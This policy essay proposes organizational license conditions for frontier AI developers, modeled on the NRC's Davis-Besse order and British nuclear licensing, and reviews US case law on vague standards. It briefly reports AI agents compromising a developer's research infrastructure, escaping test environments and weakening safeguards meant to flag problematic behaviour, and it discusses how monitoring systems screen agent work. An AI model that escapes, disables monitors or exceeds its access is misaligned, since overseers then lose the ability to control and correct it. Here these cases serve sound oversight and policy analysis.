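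FENOC consented to the order on February 26 and waived its right to a hearing, so nobody had to prove in court that its culture was poor. By then its reactor had been idle for two years, and the NRC still controlled the restart. A company with a running plant might have argued for longer. The NRC cited several sections of the Atomic Energy Act as authority, including section 182, but made no finding about the company's character.

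### What the order achieved

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC reviewed 20 independent assessments from 2004 through 2009, a total consistent with yearly assessments of four subjects over five years. The NRC also checked the assessors' credentials and did its own inspections, looking particularly for any new weakness in the safety culture.

The October 2004 engineering report in FENOC's *Confirmatory Order Independent Assessment* listed the company's use of self-assessment, the weakness that had prompted the order, among the things to improve. One of the company's responses was to consider enhancements when it next revised a procedure, by March 31, 2005. That may have been reasonable for a minor point, but a company could complete many such actions without its engineers noticing any difference.

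In July 2005 FENOC agreed to a second order, over the protection of employees who raise concerns. The NRC's *EA-04-224* records that the company would train contractors at all its nuclear plants on a safety-conscious work environment, and in return the NRC would not issue a notice of violation. In January 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had misled the NRC in 2001 about the condition of the vessel lid. In 2007 the NRC questioned how the company had handled a consultant's report that gave a new account of the corrosion, and obtained another order, which included training in what a regulator needs to know.

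In 2010, after the assessments had ended, workers found cracks in nozzles on the replacement lid before acid had done damage comparable to that found in 2002. Nobody can say how much the culture assessments contributed to this improvement, because the plant also had a new lid, new managers and an attentive regulator, and the whole industry was by then inspecting its nozzles more carefully.

The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had also failed to act on a photograph in its possession, taken in 2000, that showed evidence of the corrosion, according to Electricity Forum's *Ohio Nuclear Plant Can Reopen, Agency Says*.

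### Duties before a failure and after it

The British license requires every holder to maintain adequate staff and management systems from the start, so ONR can object before anything has gone wrong. The NRC also has binding general rules on matters such as quality assurance, corrective action and the number of licensed operators. But it cannot enforce its expectations about leadership and culture until a company fails badly enough to justify an order, which can be very specific.

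The American design interferes less with well-run companies, and officials don't have to define a good culture for everyone. But it depends on luck. At Davis-Besse the lining held, so the failure harmed nobody but was serious enough to justify a demanding order. A frontier AI developer might have a similar near miss, such as a dangerous model briefly escaping its controls, or its first serious failure might be a catastrophe. A regulator would also need something like the NRC's control over the restart, because a developer whose models were already earning money would have less reason to consent to such an order.

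### Changes since the May 2025 executive order

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, told the NRC to overhaul its rules and reduce unnecessary burdens in reactor oversight. Congress had already asked for more efficient inspections in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, so the order was only one cause of the changes that followed. The 2011 policy statement has survived, and in March 2026 *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) still cited it as Commission policy. But the NRC has changed how often and how closely its inspectors look for the traits the statement describes.

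| | Earlier practice | After the 2026 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Team inspection of how a company finds and fixes problems | Every two years, four people | Every three years, two people |
| Scope of that inspection | Four areas | The corrective action program only |
| Review of whether staff feel free to raise concerns | Part of the team inspection | An optional yearly sample |
| Cultural causes in findings | Recorded by detailed aspect | Recorded only by broad area |
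| Minor faults that inspectors write up as findings | Included some that might have led to worse | Only those with an actual impact |

Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* lists the review of obstacles to "the free flow of information" among the optional samples. Confirming a safety-conscious work environment is still one of the September procedure's objectives, but elsewhere the procedure states that inspectors "may" evaluate it. Inspectors who hear of fear or retaliation can still request a special follow-up inspection.

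The higher threshold for written findings may matter more than it appears to, because the NRC assesses safety culture by noticing when many small faults share a cause, and fewer findings give it fewer causes to compare. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, acknowledges that the higher threshold may affect cross-cutting issues and that less inspection could delay discovering early signs of decline. The detailed labels were also more useful than broad ones such as "problem identification and resolution", which covers both a company that never notices its faults and one that notices them and does nothing.

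King, the NRC's senior staff official, had a substantial case for cutting inspection hours by 38 percent. The number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years, and emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half their early rate. Over ten years, inspections of how companies find and fix problems had produced 972 findings, of which 12 were rated white. The team inspections had found none of those 12. The staff therefore wanted to abolish the routine team inspection and let regional offices send a team when they had a specific concern.

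Marzano objected that the erosion of safety culture often comes before a significant event, and that several simultaneous cuts could turn a proactive process into a reactive one. He proposed keeping a smaller team inspection every three years, and the Commission adopted that version (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). His argument has some force against King's figures, which measure events and equipment faults. These may stay rare for years while a culture gets worse, and the inspections may have helped keep them rare. Davis-Besse had looked like a good performer in the NRC's own ratings before its workers found the cavity. But the record of the team inspections is still a problem for their defenders, who would need to show that a team had caught a declining culture early.

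Later changes may get less public attention. Under a January decision, NRC staff will inform the commissioners of changes that used to need the commissioners' approval, sometimes through notes that the agency doesn't always publish, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A majority of the commissioners can still take a matter back from the staff.

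The NRC made all of these changes through its oversight program and inspection manual, without amending a binding rule. It is still working on the rules. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gave the executive order's deadline as November 23, 2026, but a September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) put at least two of the final rules in February 2027. The same timeline lists a proposed rule on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting, published in July. The staff plan to finish reviewing the new inspection program by December 2028, and the commissioners have told the staff that they can adjust the program again if safety performance declines significantly.

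## What organizational conditions for an AI developer would look like

To act before a developer's first serious failure, a regulator would need conditions written for AI companies. None of the published licensing proposals sets out such conditions in detail, but the British conditions can be adapted. Nobody has tried the drafts below on a real company. They assume that a law already requires frontier AI developers to hold a license and lets the regulator attach conditions to it.

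### Illustration 4: five draft conditions

A condition on accountable leaders might read:

> The license holder shall name a director who is accountable for the safety of its models. It shall also name a senior manager for each of training, security, internal use and release, each with authority to stop the work they manage. If the regulator finds any of these people unfit and gives reasons, the license holder shall replace them.

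Britain's Condition 12 lets ONR remove unfit supervisors, and this draft extends that power to senior managers and a director. The draft also requires the company to decide in advance who can stop which activities. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel can propose changes to the company's governance framework. An inspector would also want to know which of them can stop a training run, including outside working hours.

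The staffing condition combines a nuclear baseline with a limit on work:

> The license holder shall keep a current list of the posts, skills and working hours it needs to control the risks of its models. It shall not start or continue work unless qualified people adequately fill the posts that the work requires.

In Britain the baseline comes from guidance, whereas here it is part of the condition. The second sentence is modeled on Condition 26, which forbids operations without qualified supervisors. Under it, a company whose list called for ten testers could not launch a model with four. A company could get around this by writing a shorter list, so the regulator should have to approve the list and any cut to it.

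For reorganizations and staff cuts, the draft is close to Condition 36:

> Before making any change to its structure, staff or computing budget that may affect safety, the license holder shall classify the change by the harm it could do and justify it in writing. The license holder shall not make a change in the highest class until the regulator agrees, and shall halt any change if the regulator tells it to.

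ONR's right to withhold agreement to a serious change comes only from the companies' own procedures, so the draft writes it into the license. The draft also covers changes to the computing budget, because a developer can weaken its safeguards by cutting their computing power without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring system needs roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, an expense that would draw attention when a developer is looking for savings.

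The committee condition changes the British model more:

> The license holder shall obtain the advice of a safety committee before each major training run, each first internal use of a new model and each release. Most of the committee's members shall have no other tie to the company. If the license holder intends to reject any of the committee's advice, it shall send the regulator its reasons ten working days before it acts.

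Unlike Condition 13, the draft requires most committee members to be independent and makes the company wait before it goes against the committee's advice. The draft's three occasions match the stages that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses to group the company's controls: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal use needs an explicit mention. For example, the risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally.

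OpenAI already has a similar body, an internal Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The draft would bring in outsiders and send each rejection to the regulator. Ten days is too long in an emergency. Condition 13 lets a company get advice on urgent safety proposals by a faster route that ONR has approved beforehand, and an AI developer would need a similar route.

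The last draft covers incidents and the people who report them:

> The license holder shall record, investigate and report every incident of a kind the regulator specifies, including those its AI agents cause, and shall correct the causes. It shall not penalize anyone who reports a safety concern in good faith, whether internally or to the regulator.

Condition 7 similarly lets ONR specify incidents, but it doesn't protect the people who report them. A list would stop a company from deciding for itself that an embarrassing event was only a test result. An agent's escape from a test environment would obviously belong on it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 such escapes and wants a court to order safeguards. A licensing regulator could require both the reports and the safeguards without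 going to court first.

The regulator could check compliance with the methods nuclear inspectors use, looking mainly for the following.

| Condition | Proof | Breach | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable leaders | Signed statements of who may stop what; a stop order that staff obeyed, or a drill | Work continues after the responsible manager has stopped it, or a post has no holder | The company fills the post or confirms the manager's authority; that work waits |
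| Safety-critical posts | The approved list, payroll, and records of hours and absences | Tests run with fewer qualified people than the list requires | The company postpones or reduces the work until it fills the posts |
| Reorganizations and cuts | A register of changes with a written justification for each | The company makes a change without classifying it, or splits it to make it look minor | The regulator halts the change, and the company restores what it can |
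| Safety committee | Minutes within 14 days; the company's reply to each piece of advice | The company goes ahead without advice, or rejects it without notice | The company stops that step until the committee has met and the notice period has run |
| Incidents and reporting | The incident register, compared with the raw alerts; the later careers of people who reported | The company conceals a specified incident or punishes someone for reporting | An outside investigation at the company's expense; reinstatement of the employee |

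### Illustration 5: a safety team dissolved before a training run

Suppose a developer has a nine-person team that looks for deception and other dangerous behavior in models during training. Six weeks before the company's largest training run so far, the head of research wants to dissolve the team. Six members would move to product teams, three would leave, and AI agents would take over the routine tests.

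The draft condition on reorganizations requires the head of research to classify the change by the harm it could do. This change belongs in the highest class because the company might train a dangerous model without anyone competent watching. If the license followed ONR's practice, a qualified person who had no part in the proposal would check that classification. The written justification would list who or what would take over the work of each of the nine posts. The director responsible for safety would sign it, and the safety committee would consider it as part of its advice on the training run.

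The plan then goes to the regulator. Six weeks is 30 working days, so if the company takes ten to write the justification and the committee takes five, the regulator has 15. ONR expects 20 working days' notice even for changes in a lower class. The company will probably have to postpone either the reorganization or the run. Most companies would postpone the reorganization, because keeping nine people together for another two months is much cheaper than leaving a large data center idle.

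The regulator may halt the reorganization. If five of the nine had already taken jobs elsewhere, the regulator could stop the run under the staffing condition, because the run would no longer have qualified people in all its required posts. It could also make the run a hold point from the start, as Condition 19 lets ONR do with the stages of building a new plant.

Developers can hold back a training run, although they don't like doing it. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it did smaller runs and collected more evidence about the model's behavior. Its staff are also expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. By November the company could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report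 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI made these decisions itself after a security incident, and they don't show how it would respond to an order it disagreed with.

An inspector would find it harder to judge whether the new arrangement would be worse. Six of the nine testers would still work for the company. In product teams they might find problems earlier and get them fixed faster, but their managers would also be responsible for the launch date. The old team may have been ineffective, in which case dissolving it could be good management. The timing might lead an inspector to suspect that someone wanted the team out of the way before the run, but timing alone doesn't prove it.

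The regulator could ask for a trial instead of relying on its impression. The company would train a small model with several known flaws, and the old team and the people working under the new arrangement would each look for them without knowing what they were. If the old team found eight flaws out of ten and the other group found three, the company would have trouble justifying the change. If the results were close, the regulator would have little reason to object on grounds of competence, but it would still have to judge whether six people who could find a flaw would also be willing to report it to a manager facing a deadline.

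### From closer inspection to suspension

The first remedies in Illustration 4 are meant for companies that correct a breach once someone points it out. The regulator needs stronger measures for companies that don't, or whose breach is more serious. In the case of the dissolved team, those measures might be as follows.

| Sanction | Effect on the company | When it might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | More visits, private interviews and an agreed improvement plan | The company classified the change too low but corrected this when asked |
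| Formal notice | A legal deadline for a specific correction | The six testers have moved and no longer have time for testing |
| Limit on training | No new large runs, and no use of new models in research | The company is about to start the run without the people it needs |
| Limit on release | Current products continue, but the company can't release new ones | The company finished the run and can't show what it tested |
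| Suspension | All frontier development stops | The company hid the change or ignored a limit |
| Revocation | The company loses the license and must apply again | The company has new leaders and still can't be trusted with the work |

The regulator should be able to skip steps when the danger is immediate. It would also have to decide what a limit on training covers, because a narrow limit can miss its purpose, as OpenAI's experience shows. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model then in development, to its more secure research environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. The computing power allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Those figures imply that total computing power in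 these workloads fell by only about 2 percent.

Such a shift is fine if the problem is one dangerous model. But if the company has too few competent testers, it can move its computers to the next model and have the same problem there. A sanction for an organizational breach should therefore cover all of the company's frontier training and specify what the company may use the idle computers for. Safety research would be a sensible exception. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. The regulator would still have to check whether work labeled as safety research qualifies, since research into making a model follow instructions can also make it a better product.

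### Existing users during a suspension

During a suspension, the company could keep serving its current models while it stopped training, stopped using new models internally and released nothing new. Customers might notice only that the next version was late. The suspension order would have to allow repairs so that the company could fix any security hole it found in the meantime.

If a model already in service is dangerous, or the company can no longer monitor it, the company has to stop the service. Condition 31 lets ONR set how quickly a plant must shut down, and an AI regulator would need the same flexibility. An agent that was breaking into other companies' computers should be shut down within minutes. A hospital that used the same model to translate for patients would need weeks to find a replacement, and should get them if the danger allowed it.

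Developers could prepare for this while still in good standing. Condition 11 requires nuclear companies to rehearse their emergency arrangements. A similar condition for AI could require developers to keep an older model to fall back on, rehearse the switch to it, and give customers a way to retrieve their data. The fallback model would also need checking, because it might have the same fault.

A suspended company would still have models that a foreign government might want to steal, and it might dismiss guards and testers to save money. The conditions on staffing and security should therefore still apply, and the company should perhaps have to set aside money for them in advance. Suspension has no effect on a model that the company has already published for anyone to download. For other models, a company with very large numbers of dependent users would be partly protected, as Sellafield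 is, because the regulator would hesitate to stop the service. The regulator would have less reason to hesitate over banning new training.

### Where the nuclear analogy strains

A nuclear license applies to a fenced site. Condition 5 requires a company to get ONR's consent before sending most nuclear material anywhere in the country except another relevant site. The company must keep a record of each consignment for 30 years, or for 50 years after the theft if it is stolen. A frontier model, by contrast, is a set of files that can be stored in several rented data centers at once, perhaps in different countries.

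The nearest equivalent to the fence around a nuclear site would be a register of every complete copy of a frontier model, showing where it is and who can access it. The developer would need the regulator's consent to move a copy outside approved systems. This safeguard is weaker than the nuclear one because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so nothing would be missing to reveal the theft, as there would be with uranium. An inspector visiting the developer's offices would also see very little without access to its computer logs.

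An AI developer can also need to change its safety measures faster than a notice period would allow. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with new restrictions, paused some training for two weeks, and tightened the rules for Astra on August 7. If OpenAI had been required to give 20 working days' notice of the first change, a notice period starting on July 20 would not have ended by August 7, 14 working days later.

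Those changes made the company safer, so a rule that delayed them would have done harm. The condition on reorganizations should let a developer tighten its safeguards at once and tell the regulator the next day, but make it wait before loosening them. Many changes, however, tighten some safeguards and loosen others. Moving ten security engineers from the public product to the training systems makes the training systems more secure and the product less so, and a company in a hurry would report only the improvement.

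If an AI developer's parent or largest investor controls its computers as well as its budget, the company named on the license might be unable to keep its promises. Blockport reports that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's rules and OpenAI OpCo LLC for complying with California's. A regulator would need to know whether such a subsidiary could delay a training run that the rest of the group wanted.

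A nuclear site license binds only the subsidiary that holds it. An AI license could also require the parent company to sign, or require a contract that reserves enough computing power for tests and monitoring even if the parent's plans change. If the parent withdrew that computing power, the regulator could act against the parent directly. This would be harder with a cloud provider that was only a supplier, and if the provider refused to sign, a small developer could be left without computing power.

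### Who is a qualified person when AI does the research

The British conditions on competence are about people. Verma and Williams (2025) note in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* that the nuclear industry has long regarded its workers as an essential safety system. At the leading AI developers, however, AI agents now do much of the work that such conditions would cover.

Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives more detail. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. The share was below 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, but does none of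 it fully autonomously. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from July. Claude rated the tasks itself, so a regulator should want someone else to repeat the rating. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators monitor such figures.

At OpenAI in mid-August, agents did 3.1 standard workdays of work for every workday by humans in the research organization. Employees still set priorities and decided whether to enlarge, pause or deploy a system. Over the preceding six months, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By October, according to EconoTimes, agents finished 35 percent of tasks of that length without help, up from 13 percent in March. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign,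 so the increase may not come only from better agents.

An agent could in principle take a competence test, and it might do better than many engineers, but its competence is uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at an estimated 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs and only 25 percent of tasks in writing the code that serves models. An agent's record also becomes outdated when the company replaces the underlying model, and a hundred copies of an agent may all make the same mistake. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

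For these reasons a license should probably treat the agent as equipment and require the person supervising it to be qualified. Condition 27 already has a suitable rule for equipment. A plant may not operate unless its safety mechanisms are properly connected and in good working order. Under the same rule, agents couldn't work on a frontier model while their monitors were switched off or untested. The supervisor would need to be qualified for the particular kind of task, since someone who can spot a bad training run may not recognize bad security code.

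The baseline would then have to count hours of supervision as well as people. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a researcher who works eight hours is responsible for about 25 hours of agents' work. If the researcher can spend half the day checking it, each hour of checking must cover more than six hours of work. These are averages, and the heaviest users run far more agents than the median researcher.

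Monitoring systems do most of the checking instead. 凤凰网 reports that an automatic system at Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. One reviewer could read 50 transcripts in a week, so whether the staffing is adequate depends almost entirely on whether the system picks the right 50.

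An inspector could test this by having qualified people read 500 transcripts chosen at random from the others. If they found nothing serious, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would mean up to 600 unseen serious cases a week. A larger sample would narrow the range but require more readers. The company's baseline could include posts for this work.

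People can also lose the knowledge they need to supervise. According to OpenAI, several teams that used to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw fewer people come to their office hours in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This saves time, and the problems may well be getting solved faster. But an AI developer would need staff who can recognize an agent's bad answer, just as a nuclear company has to keep enough expertise to recognize a contractor's. Having staff practice without agents, or giving them blind tests with planted errors, would show whether they could still do this.

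The pressure to cut staff will probably grow. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said in answer to a hypothetical question that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents. That doesn't mean OpenAI plans such a cut, and it put more effort into safety work over the same year. But under the draft conditions, a company that wanted to replace safety staff with agents would first have to justify that change to its resources.

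### When nobody knows what is safe enough

The organizational conditions on nuclear operators support a technical argument that engineers know how to make. A reactor's safety case sets limits on temperature and pressure, and the organization has to keep the plant within them. Verma and Williams attribute the safety of existing reactors partly to decades of trial and error.

Frontier AI has no comparable limits. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests, only as an illustration, that a developer might have to prove that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The paper also says that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance about more dangerous future systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents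 before continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs. But it calls full safety cases an aspiration and expresses doubt that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

A critic could conclude that organizational conditions are premature, because nobody can say how many testers a developer needs without knowing what makes a model safe enough.

Organizational duties arguably matter more when technical standards are unsettled. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that general principles suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behavior is best. They recommend starting mainly with principles, watching closely how developers comply, building up the regulator's expertise quickly, and adding more specific rules over time. They assume that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate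 than to write detailed rules for it. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's interest, so they want close oversight as well as principles. They accept that principles cost more to enforce than rules and give companies less certainty.

OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer gives the reply some support. No law or agreed technical standard specified such a pause as the right response to what the company's agents had done. People had to notice the problem, understand it, and have enough authority to stop valuable work. A company without such people could have continued the work, and an outdated technical rule might have allowed it.

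The reply is stronger for some draft conditions than for others. A company can report an incident, tell the regulator that it is overruling its committee, or name the person who may stop a run, even if researchers disagree about what makes a model safe. The staffing condition depends much more on a technical standard. Until someone decides what the tests must establish, a regulator can check that the company has the ten testers it listed and gives them time to work, but it can't be confident that ten is the right number.

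## Vagueness, official discretion and fair procedure

Suppose a regulator refuses to license an AI developer because its managers don't listen to their engineers. The company might reply that nobody had told it how much listening the law required. It might say that the official dislikes the company, perhaps because its chief executive has criticized the government, and is using culture as a pretext. Or it might accept that the standard is clear and the official honest, but complain that it never saw the evidence and cannot appeal.

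Complaints about vague rules, official discretion and unfair procedure need different remedies. Even when a rule is precise enough for every company to know what to do, a hostile official can still enforce it against only one of them. An appeal is little help to a company that couldn't have known what the law required. American courts have dealt with all three problems in disputes over liquor stores, lawyers, films and newspaper boxes.

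### Fair notice

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village rule requiring a license for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a record shop that also sold pipes, had sued before the village enforced the rule against it, arguing that the wording was too vague to follow. The Court held that a business challenging a whole law for vagueness must show that the law is vague in every application, and this one plainly covered some of Flipside's goods. It also explained that courts are more lenient with economic regulation because businesses can read the law before they act and can often ask the regulator what it means. Courts are stricter when a law carries criminal penalties, and strictest when it might inhibit free speech.

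Under that test, a license condition requiring a sound safety culture would probably survive a challenge to the whole condition, because a company that fired everyone who reported a fault would breach it on any reading.

A company has a better argument if the regulator applies a broad standard in a way nobody expected. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) concerned isolated swear words on two Fox awards shows and about seven seconds of nudity in an ABC drama, all broadcast in 2002 and 2003. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, announced a stricter policy on such brief lapses. It then applied the policy to the earlier broadcasts and fined ABC and its affiliated stations about $1.24 million. It did not fine Fox, but the finding against Fox could still have hurt the network's reputation and counted against it later. The Supreme Court set aside the findings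 against both networks because the commission had not given them fair notice. The Court did not decide whether the stricter policy was too vague.

An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. If its guidance had always left performance ratings to the company, the regulator could not fairly refuse a license because managers gave low ratings last year to people who delayed launches. It would have to announce the new expectation first. A published finding of poor culture might also give the company grounds to sue, even without a penalty.

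### Refusing a disfavored company

In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), an applicant for a liquor store license in Atlanta said she met every requirement and that the city had turned her down without giving a reason. She alleged that the city granted licenses only to people the local aldermen approved. A federal appeals court held that if she proved this, the trial judge should stop the city from denying licenses under that system until it had set ascertainable standards and a fair procedure.

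*Hornsby* is a useful precedent for an AI developer, but its reach is uncertain. A regional federal appeals court decided it, and the Supreme Court later held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that a person seeking a hearing over a government benefit generally needs a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of getting it. An official with very wide discretion can argue that a first-time applicant had only a hope, while a company that already holds a license is in a stronger position.

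The closest established equivalent to a culture test is American states' requirement that lawyers have "good moral character." New Mexico refused to let Rudolph Schware take its bar examination because years earlier he had used false names, been arrested several times and belonged to the Communist Party. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957). It held that a state may require good character, but that any qualification must have a rational connection with fitness to practice law.

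The Court decided *Konigsberg v. State Bar of California* the same day. The applicant had refused to answer questions about his political associations. The majority found too little evidence against his character and warned that "good moral character" is "unusually ambiguous", so officials can easily adapt it to their own views. The Court nevertheless left the requirement in place. California rejected Konigsberg again, this time expressly for obstructing its inquiry by refusing to answer, and in 1961 the Court upheld that decision five to four.

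The Supreme Court upheld New York's version of the test against a broader challenge in *Law Students Civil Rights Research Council v. Wadmond* (1971), also by five to four. The majority held that long usage had given the requirement well-defined limits, and that New York's officials read it as covering only "dishonorable conduct relevant to the legal profession".

A licensing body for AI could copy the narrow reading. The NRC's commissioners did something similar at Three Mile Island when they counted only conduct that bears on safety. But a new regulator has no long-established usage to rely on, and a company has far more conduct to search through than a single lawyer does. An official who wants to find a bad meeting or a bullied engineer among 5,000 employees will almost certainly find one, and can then ignore the same thing at a rival. The second *Konigsberg* decision suggests that a company's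 refusal to let assessors see its records or talk to its staff would be a firmer ground for denying a license.

### When a license touches speech

Courts tolerate much less official discretion when a license controls speech. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), an Ohio city had let its mayor decide who could put newspaper boxes on public sidewalks, on any terms the mayor thought "necessary and reasonable". The Supreme Court ruled, four to three, that a newspaper could challenge this power without first applying for a permit, because a publisher who fears refusal may soften its criticism of the mayor. The ordinance required the mayor to give reasons for a refusal but set no standard for those reasons. The majority contrasted such laws with building permit laws, which officials can rarely use to censor anyone.

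In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned Ronald Freedman's conviction for showing a film in a cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but the Court objected to the delay the law allowed, because an exhibitor who appealed against the board could wait months for a ruling. The Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, must grant the license or go to court within a short fixed time, and must allow for a prompt decision by a judge.

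Whether an AI developer could use these cases depends on whether building a model counts as speech. One argument that it does relies on decisions such as *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Another is that a developer decides what its model will and won't tell people, somewhat as an editor does, and the public has an interest in receiving the answers. The opposing argument is that training a model is a vast calculation that produces a file of numbers nobody can read. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but let Congress regulate what the code did. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

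The answer may differ from one license condition to another. A rule requiring ten qualified testers resembles a building permit requirement, regardless of what the model later outputs. A power to refuse a license because of a company's "values" is closer to the power at issue in *Lakewood*, since officials could use it against a developer whose model gave answers they disliked. A chief executive's criticism of the government is also speech, even if AI models are not. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce companies into punishing or suppressing someone's speech. But a company that alleges retaliation has to show that its speech was the reason for a refusal, which is hard when the official can point to a long and partly accurate report on its culture.

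### What judges can review

An American licensing body would also need a statute that clearly covers organizations. Judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). They now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. Suppose Congress required developers to maintain a "risk management program", as Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, and the agency read this to include whether staff feel free to object. A judge who thought the phrase meant only written procedures would reject that reading.

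Congress can still give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it rationally. *Loper Bright* therefore gives drafters a reason to name leadership and culture explicitly, but a broad phrase that settles the agency's authority will worsen the problems of notice and favoritism. Under the decision, judges still usually defer to an agency's findings of fact. If the statute clearly allowed a culture test, a company that disputed what the assessors had concluded from their interviews would still find it hard to win.

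Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency must normally give a license holder written notice of the facts at issue and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the license. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. In a dispute over dangerous AI, an agency would often invoke the safety exception.

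Britain gives an unsuccessful applicant for a nuclear site licence less recourse. The applicant can ask ONR to review the process it followed, or ask a court for judicial review, but has no statutory appeal. In judicial review, the judge considers whether ONR acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, not whether the company deserved a licence. If ONR refused a licence because of inadequate staffing, the refusal would stand even if another expert could reasonably have found the staffing adequate. A company that receives an improvement notice has a fuller right of appeal, to an employment tribunal that can cancel or change the notice.

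One argument for this arrangement is that a tribunal with less knowledge of reactors than ONR might license a dangerous company. Applicants also have many chances to correct faults before a refusal, because ONR is in contact with them for a long time. This makes refusals rarer, but it gives a company little protection if its relationship with its inspectors has broken down.

### The restrictions of June 2026

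In June 2026 the American government stopped one developer's models and limited another's without any licensing law. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. The White House expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. The Miami Herald, citing a person close to the company, reported that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

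On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before any foreign national, including foreign employees at its American offices, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter relied on two export control powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a license because foreign military intelligence services might obtain an item. Mayer Brown calls this use of the powers novel, since Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*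 also notes that the military intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries.

After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether using a model through the internet is an "export". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the question. The export control law also exempts such controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review, so challengers can mainly argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

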